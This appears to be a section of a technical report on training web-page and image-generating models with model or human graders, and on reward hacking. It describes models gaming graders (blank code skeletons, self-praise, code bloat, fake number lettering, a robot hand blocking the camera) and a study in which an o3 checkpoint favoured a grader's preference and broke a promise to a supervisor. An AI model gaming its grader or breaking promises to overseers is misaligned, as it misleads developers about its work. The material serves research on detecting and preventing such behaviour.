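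The researchers trained another version on GPT-5-mini's scores for the same kinds of faults. GPT-5-mini scored that version higher than the one trained with programs, but GPT-5.2 and people scored it lower. If the researchers had used only GPT-5-mini to measure progress, they would have chosen the wrong version.

A second measure can also reveal that one quality has improved at another's expense. The Qwen team got higher test scores when its reward came from a judge that operates pages than when it came from judges that don't. But in the study by Wang and colleagues, a reward from such a judge made games work better and look worse:

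| Training signal, with each row adding to the one above | Looks | Function |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 56.1 |
| A judge that plays the game | 71.3 | 60.5 |
| A penalty for looking worse than a game by GPT-5.5 | 82.3 | 58.2 |
| Extra credit for code that worked | 87.5 | 63.2 |

On a separate test of ordinary websites, accuracy rose from 48.8% to 52.2% after training with the playing judge alone. A developer who looked only at that test would have missed the 10-point drop in the games' scores for looks.

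The last row of the table addresses a weakness of GRPO, which gives every part of a page the same advantage. If a booking page has a working calendar but an ugly header, training treats both alike. Wang and colleagues recorded which functions ran each time the judge's action succeeded. In a page with a positive advantage, those functions get a weight of

1 + 0.5 × 0.9^*d*

where *d* is 0 for the innermost function running and increases by 1 for each function that called it. Other code has a weight of 1. The function that selects Thursday would get 1.5, and the one that called it would get 1.45. In a page with a negative advantage, the plus becomes a minus, so the working calendar code gets only half as much blame as the rest. A program then rescales the weights so that the page's average advantage stays the same.

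GPT-5.6 Terra was the judge during training. The game benchmark used a different model to play the games, which makes the gains more convincing than if the same judge had measured them. However, the study doesn't report whether people preferred the games.

Errors in a test can also make training look more effective than it is. In *CogEvol*, a fault in the test software sent models a template instead of the user's topic, which inflated the apparent gain from reinforcement learning until the developers found the fault.

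### Training on designers' feedback

People can supply the training signal as well as check its effect. For *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) had 21 designers at Apple give four forms of feedback on model-made screens. Each designer spent ten and a half minutes on each form, or about 3.7 hours per form for the whole group. The study could therefore compare how useful each form was for the same amount of designers' time.

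The researchers turned all the feedback into pairs of screens, with one marked as better:

- For rankings, designers chose the better of two screens.
- For comments, designers listed faults in writing, and a model revised the screen to fix them.
- For sketches, designers marked places on the screen and attached a comment to each. A model then revised the screen, using the code for each marked element.
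- For revisions, designers edited the screen themselves in design software.

Six members of the research team looked at samples of these pairs without knowing which screen was supposed to be better. The table shows how often they agreed with the label, and how the training affected a Qwen model:

| Feedback | Screens or pairs | Agreement | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 1,063 | 49.2% | Slightly worse than before |
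| Comments | 152 | 57.3% | No clear improvement |
| Sketches | 181 | 63.6% | Best result |
| Revisions | 64 | 76.1% | Second-best form of feedback |

The researchers think sketches beat revisions because they had nearly three times as many sketches, which made up for the lower agreement on them. Rankings were by far the quickest to collect, but agreement on them was no better than chance.

Ranking could be hard even for a careful designer, because the researchers had already removed the weakest screens and the choice was often between two similar ones. A revised screen differs from the original because someone has fixed a fault, so it is easier to see which is better. Part of the advantage of revisions may therefore come from easier comparisons.

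Training had two stages. The researchers first used the pairs to train a reward model, a small model that scores screenshots. In the second stage, the Qwen model generated 32 pages for each description, the reward model scored them, and training made the top-scoring page more likely relative to another page chosen at random. The reward model had started from UIClip, the screenshot scorer. UIClip improved the Qwen model even without the designers' feedback, so the sketches can't account for all of the gain over the original model.

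People judged the final results, so the reward model didn't grade its own effect. But they were the same six members of the research team, and they made only 405 comparisons among six models, or about 27 for each pair. They didn't know which model had made each screen, which limits favouritism, but their taste may differ from other designers'. In a second test with the same judges, a newer Qwen model trained with the sketch-based reward model beat GPT-5. All these comparisons used still images, so they can't show whether the pages were easier to use.

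Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback*, tested feedback from use. They recorded 24 people carrying out tasks on 200 model-made websites and compared four sources of criticism:

| Source | Criticisms |
|---|---|
| A model that watched the recordings | 585 |
| The users' own written comments | 341 |
| An agent that operated the sites | 544 |
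| An agent that only read the code | 2,979 |

A coding agent repaired the sites using each set of criticisms. A repaired site doesn't show a model how to build the site properly from the start, so the researchers put each correction into the record of the original build, at the step where the original agent had written the faulty code. They then trained the model on the corrected record.

People compared websites made by the resulting models. For both models the researchers trained, criticisms based on the recordings led to the highest rating. Criticisms based only on code led to the lowest, even though there were about five times as many code-only criticisms. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the order could change in a larger study.

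## How agents exploit perceptual graders, and what limits it

Training on a judge's scores rewards whatever raises them, including qualities the judge overrates. Suppose a judge scores booking pages slightly too high when they contain a lot of code. This error rarely matters if the clinic only uses the judge to compare two finished pages. But if a developer uses it to reward thousands of attempts, the agent gets a slightly higher reward each time its code is longer, so it learns to write more code.

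The mistake matters more as the agent improves. Early in training, an agent can gain a lot by fixing real faults, such as a calendar that runs off the screen. Once most of those are gone, the judge's mistakes account for a larger share of the remaining differences in score, and GRPO can magnify them. If four pages are equally good, but the two with short code score 4.0 and the two with longer code score 4.1, the average is 4.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05. The pages with short code then get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1. Scores of 2 and 4 would give the same advantages, so training pushes towards longer code as hard as it would towards pages that were two points better.

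Random errors do less harm. In *WebCoder* (2026), which trains agents to build web pages, grading one screenshot repeatedly gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise of that size can hide small differences between pages and slow learning, but the agent can't exploit it because it doesn't favour any kind of page.

The Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* that sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective inevitably leads to reward hacking. The argument depends on the optimisation being sustained. A developer can stop early, change the judge or give it better evidence, but it is hard to know when to do so.

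### Two early cases

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how researchers trained simulated robots without writing down a goal:

1. A person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the one that comes closer to the goal.
2. A program works out a reward function that explains the person's choices.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the robot on that reward function, and the person judges new clips.

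A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time. But a robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Adding thick white lines to the scene solved this problem by helping people judge depth.

The robot didn't need a concept of deception, because training reinforced movements that looked right from that angle. The case also shows that human graders can be exploited. Giving the same graders better evidence fixed the problem. Patients who vote on screenshots of the booking page similarly can't see what the screenshots leave out.

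In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) found a comparable weakness in a model judge. They trained Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to follow prompts more closely. LLaVA, a model that reads images, described each picture, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt in meaning. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to put text resembling the number on the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture showed eight turtles under garbled lettering that resembled "six turtles". The lettering misled LLaVA about the number, so the generator earned the reward without learning to draw the right number of animals.

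### Blank pages, self-praise and longer code

Programmatic checks had similar problems. In *BoT-GRPO*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write web apps. In one run, the reward came only from a compiler, which turns code into a form the browser can run, and a linter, which flags suspicious code. The share of apps that compiled rose to about 74%, but the apps rendered as blank pages. The model had learned to write a small valid skeleton and fill the rest with placeholders and repetition. Adding a model judge that read the code improved the apps' quality, and adding a second judge that looked at screenshots improved it a little more.

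*Vero* (2026) trained models to answer questions about images. Early versions praised their own answers, for example by claiming to have satisfied all the requirements. These remarks gave the user no information but could raise the score the judge gave. The developers instructed the judge to penalise such remarks, and the self-praise stopped.

The Qwen team trained agents to build web pages, the same kind of work as the clinic's page, with three judges. Two were static judges, which the team calls visual and hybrid, and the third was the interactive judge that operates the page. Under the static judges, the agents wrote more and more styling and script code, which raised their scores. Under the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and scores on test tasks were higher.

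A page with more working features needs more code, so longer code isn't a fault in itself, but the lower test scores make hacking the likelier explanation. The team thinks the interactive judge avoided the problem because its reward comes from what a page does when someone uses it. That may be only part of the reason, since this judge also reads the code. A recording of a button that does nothing may outweigh the good impression that long code makes. The curves track a coding score, so they don't show how much more people would like the pages.

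### What Visual-ERM found, and what a plateau proves

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-ERM*, studied models that turn a picture of a chart, table or drawing into code. They showed how two common rewards can give high scores to faulty copies:

| Reward | What it compares | Score for a faulty copy | Errors it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEDS | The text and structure of the table's code | 0.92 out of 1 | Wrong levels of headings and wrong numbers in cells |
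| DINO similarity | General visual features of the two images | Above 0.99 out of 1 | Wrong colour scale, bubble positions and vertical axis |

TEDS never looks at the rendered table. DINO tolerates small shifts, which can change the data on a chart.

Visual-ERM, the model that Liu and colleagues trained as an alternative, compares the two images and lists each error with its type, place and severity. The reward for a copy is then

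reward = 1 if the code renders + (1 − total severity / highest total severity in the batch)

If the worst copy in a batch has a total severity of 10, a copy that renders and has a total severity of 4 gets 1 + (1 − 4/10) = 1.6. A model can also use the list to see what to repair. Three rounds of this feedback raised one model's average score on charts from 69.6 to 77.6, while three rounds of reviewing its own work lowered it to 65.7.

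When the researchers trained a model to copy charts, the text-based and DINO rewards rose quickly and then levelled off. The Visual-ERM reward kept rising. Liu and colleagues interpret the plateaus as a sign of reward hacking, but their results on separate benchmarks support this only in part:

| Task | Before this training | TEDS reward | DINO reward | Visual-ERM reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 69.6 | Not tested | 76.1 | 78.0 |
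| Tables | 76.8 | 74.8 | 65.3 | 79.5 |
| Drawings (different starting model) | 87.9 | Not tested | 86.3 | 91.6 |

On charts, the DINO reward levelled off, but training with it still raised the benchmark score by 6.5 points, more than three-quarters of the gain from Visual-ERM. On tables, training with the same type of reward lowered the score by 11.5 points. A plateau in the reward alone therefore doesn't show whether training raised or lowered the score.

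A reward can level off because it has almost no room left to rise, as when a faulty chart already scores above 0.99. The agent may also have reached the limit of its ability, or the training settings may have stopped it from trying anything new. Another possibility is that the agent is exploiting the reward, but a reward can also keep rising while this happens, so a steady rise doesn't rule out exploitation.

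Even the drop on tables may not be exploitation. Tables are mostly text, and DINO detects wrong text poorly, so training may have let the model's accuracy slip because mistakes in wording and numbers barely lowered its score. This loss of accuracy harms the user just as much as exploitation would, but searching the output for a trick wouldn't reveal it.

The finer-grained reward gave the best average on all three tasks, which is good evidence that detail helps. But it is still an imperfect judge, with an F1 score of only 0.447 under the more lenient matching rule on a test of 1,335 image pairs with known errors. The best general model tested scored slightly lower. Part of the chart score also comes from a GPT model, and Visual-ERM was trained on labels from GPT-5-mini, so the two may share some biases. Human comparisons would show how much of the gain users notice.

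### Models that aim for the grader's approval

The robot put its hand in front of the camera without knowing that a grader existed, but a language model can predict how its work will probably be graded and tailor the work to that prediction. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking because a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as its grader rewards good behaviour, and a model can hack a test out of narrow habit without reasoning about the grader.

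In one of the researchers' examples, a version of OpenAI's o3 had to produce a random odd number. A stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Such examples show that reward-seeking occurs but not how common it is, and a model may also act on beliefs about its grader without mentioning them. The researchers therefore measured it by changing what models believed:

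1. They generated thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In these, the grader rewards one harmless coding habit, such as using double quotation marks, while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and counted how often each used double quotation marks.

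If the first copy uses them in 70% of tasks and the second in 30% (invented figures), the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. Swapping the preferences matters because a model that learned only the grader's preferences might infer that users share them.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from one training run of o3 that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training. The gaps between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less.

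A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often it broke the promise:

| What the documents described | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
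| The grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task therefore didn't make it less honest. The large gap appeared because it became far more honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

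Training a model to hack also made it more reward-seeking. On one coding habit, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in an OpenAI model that had learned to cheat on programming tests, and from 2 to 15 points in a Moonshot model.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run and mostly from short coding tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways. None of the experiments used a perceptual grader, so applying the result to web pages is an extrapolation. A developer could test whether it holds by replacing quotation marks with a neutral design choice, such as rounded or square corners. If page-building agents behave the same way, a high score from a known judge is weak evidence of how an agent will design when it expects a different judge or none.

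### Hacking or a bad criterion

An agent can also fully meet the criteria and still build pages that people don't want. A more careful judge would reward the same pages, so the developer has to change the criteria.

The reward in *WebUIProof* (2026) includes small bonuses for richer code, such as a more developed component structure, to discourage pages that look acceptable but do nothing. If an agent responds by adding components that users don't need, it is following the reward as written. Likewise, a rubric that gives points for lively animation will produce animated pages, which some of the clinic's older patients may find distracting. Criteria can also narrow the range of designs, as their wording did in the Anthropic engineer's loop, and models' designs already tend to resemble one another.

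The developer can tell the two problems apart by checking whether the judge's description of a page is true. If the judge gives credit for a working calendar but the calendar doesn't respond, the judge has made a mistake that training may be exploiting. If the judge correctly reports that the page has plenty of lively animation, the problem is the criterion that gives credit for it.

It isn't always clear whether a generator is exploiting its grader. The pictures in Black and colleagues' experiment became more like cartoons, although the reward didn't explicitly include style. The researchers suggest that the generator had mostly seen animals ride bicycles or play chess in illustrations, or that LLaVA, the grader, recognises simple cartoons more easily. Only the second explanation involves the grader, and the pictures alone can't show which is right.

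### Detecting the gap and deciding when to stop

Suppose a company trains an agent to build booking pages and uses a model judge for the reward. At three points in training, people compare the agent's pages with pages that the original version built for the same new briefs. All the figures are invented:

| Checkpoint | Judge's score | Human win rate against the original | Code length (original = 1) |
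|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 50% | 1 |
| Middle | 78 | 61% | 1.3 |
| Late | 90 | 54% | 2.4 |

The original's win rate is 50% by definition. Up to the middle checkpoint, the judge's score and the human win rate both rise, and the code grows moderately. After that, the judge's score rises by another 12 points, but the human win rate falls by 7 percentage points and the code nearly doubles in length. A company that compared only the first and last versions would miss this decline, because people still slightly prefer the last version to the original.

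The fall could be due to chance, because with 200 votes at each checkpoint, the 95% interval for the change runs from a drop of about 17 points to a rise of about 3. The company can get a clearer answer by having people compare middle and late pages directly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the middle version has a strength of 0.61 / 0.39 = 1.56 relative to the original, and the late version has 0.54 / 0.46 = 1.17. The middle version should therefore win 1.56 / (1.56 + 1.17), or 57%, of direct comparisons. If it does, about 190 votes are enough to rule out an even split. Establishing the 7-point fall by comparing each version with the original would take about 760 votes in total.

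The company should pause training at the late checkpoint without waiting for those votes, because more training on the same judge would probably widen any gap. If the direct comparison confirms the fall, the company should go back to the middle checkpoint. It should also decide in advance when to pause, for example whenever the judge's score rises between two checks and the human win rate doesn't, because a rising score makes it tempting to continue.

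Black and colleagues stopped in a similar way, looking through the checkpoints and choosing the last one before the images deteriorated. In another experiment, they trained with one scoring model and measured the results with a second. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the second model's score began to fall within 25,000 uses of the reward. According to research they cite, the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model may work no better than stopping early.

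Before training resumes, the company needs to know why people liked the late pages less:

| Explanation | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | A second group of voters finds no fall | Continue, with more votes at each check |
| A bad criterion | The judge describes the pages correctly, but people dislike what it rewards | Rewrite the criterion |
| Hacking | The judge gives pages credit for qualities that they lack | Repair the judge or its evidence |

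The growth in code is a clue but doesn't settle the question. The company can strip some late pages of all code that doesn't affect what they show or do, then have the judge score them again. If the scores fall, the judge is rewarding extra code that no patient could notice. If the scores stay the same, the extra code probably produces something visible, and the voters' written reasons may show what they disliked.

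### Remedies

A developer can make exploitation harder, look for the cases that remain, and repair the judge after finding one.

When a judge uses the live product, agents find it harder to earn credit for features that don't work, and the Qwen team's results are the best evidence for this here. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes a related system, ProRe, whose judge collects its own evidence by testing the live environment. This made the rewards more precise and the trained agents more successful. But a judge that operates pages can neglect their appearance, as Wang and colleagues found with browser games, so the developer still needs to grade appearance separately.

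Hard gates like those in the clinic's rubric also help. *CommerceVibe* (2026), which trains a model to design product advertisements, first checks that the output is valid and has the right content. A model judge then scores six qualities from 1 to 5, including whether the text is faithful to the product information, and a formula turns the scores into a reward between −1 and 1. The formula penalizes low scores so heavily that an advertisement with a 2 for faithfulness and a 5 on everything else gets −1.

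The same formula also caps the reward. An advertisement that scores 4 on all six qualities already earns the maximum of 1, so raising the 4s to 5s gains nothing. This removes the incentive to seek the highest scores, where the judge's mistakes may matter most, but it also stops training from making good work excellent.

*Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026) scores slides with the plain average of five programmatic checks instead of a model judge, so a slide that scored 0 for readable fonts could still get 0.8 overall. A gate on font readability would reject that slide, but a gate catches only the failures it tests for. Most of Yang and colleagues' blank pages would pass a gate that checks whether code compiles, though they would fail the clinic's first gate, which requires a working booking.

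A judge that plays no part in training can reveal gains that appear only in the training judge's scores. Yang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the reward and Claude Opus 4.6 to compare the finished pages. The second judge was given the request and the rendered pages but not the code. However, the two models may share preferences because both come from Anthropic. An independent judge also loses its value if the developer keeps using it to choose among checkpoints, because each choice favours versions that benefit from its mistakes.

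A measure that works in a completely different way can serve as a check on a model judge. *WebCoder* pairs its judge with a pixel comparison when the task is to copy a page. In one example, a good copy scored 1.0 for visual fidelity and 0.92 on the pixel measure, and a worse one scored 0.75 and 0.66. If the judge's score rose while the pixel score fell, the developer would have a reason to look at the pages.

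These checks are still needed even if a grader agrees well with people at one point in training. The reward in *WebGen-R1* correlated at 0.762 with three developers' ratings of 101 websites, so a linear fit to the reward would leave 42% of the variation in the ratings unexplained (1 − 0.762²). Some of that is noise in the ratings, but some may come from mistakes in the reward that an agent could learn to exploit with further training.

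Human auditors find more exploits when they concentrate on the highest-scoring pages, because successful exploits tend to end up there. Suppose, for illustration, that an exploit occurs in 1% of all pages but in 10% of the top-scoring ones. An auditor who checks 30 random pages has a 26% chance of finding at least one case, while an auditor who checks 30 top-scoring pages has a 96% chance. DeepMind (2017), which worked with OpenAI on the robot experiments, notes that people reviewed only about 0.1% of the agent's behaviour, and that continued feedback let them spot and correct problems. Like the human raters, auditors should use the pages as well as look at them.

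Random audits are still worth doing. If an agent neglects something the judge ignores, as may have happened with the text in tables, the fault can be as common in ordinary pages as in top-scoring ones.

Once auditors find an exploit, the developer can change the judge. The Qwen team did this repeatedly while training agents on programming tasks. A monitor searched the record of each attempt for known shortcuts and reduced the reward when it found one. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent looked for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list. On three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed using a flagged shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

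The 0.56% includes only shortcuts that the monitor recognises, so the true share may be higher. The rise in clean passes is more encouraging, but it could include some undetected shortcuts. The survey of agents that operate interfaces describes another approach, WebRL, which keeps retraining its reward model on the agent's latest attempts. The survey concludes that keeping judges robust under sustained optimisation is still an open problem.

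Because a changed judge may be stricter or more lenient than before, the developer should also have it score a fixed set of old pages. A reward-seeking agent may learn what the new judge rewards, so the developer needs to repeat the human comparisons after each repair, on briefs the agent hasn't seen.
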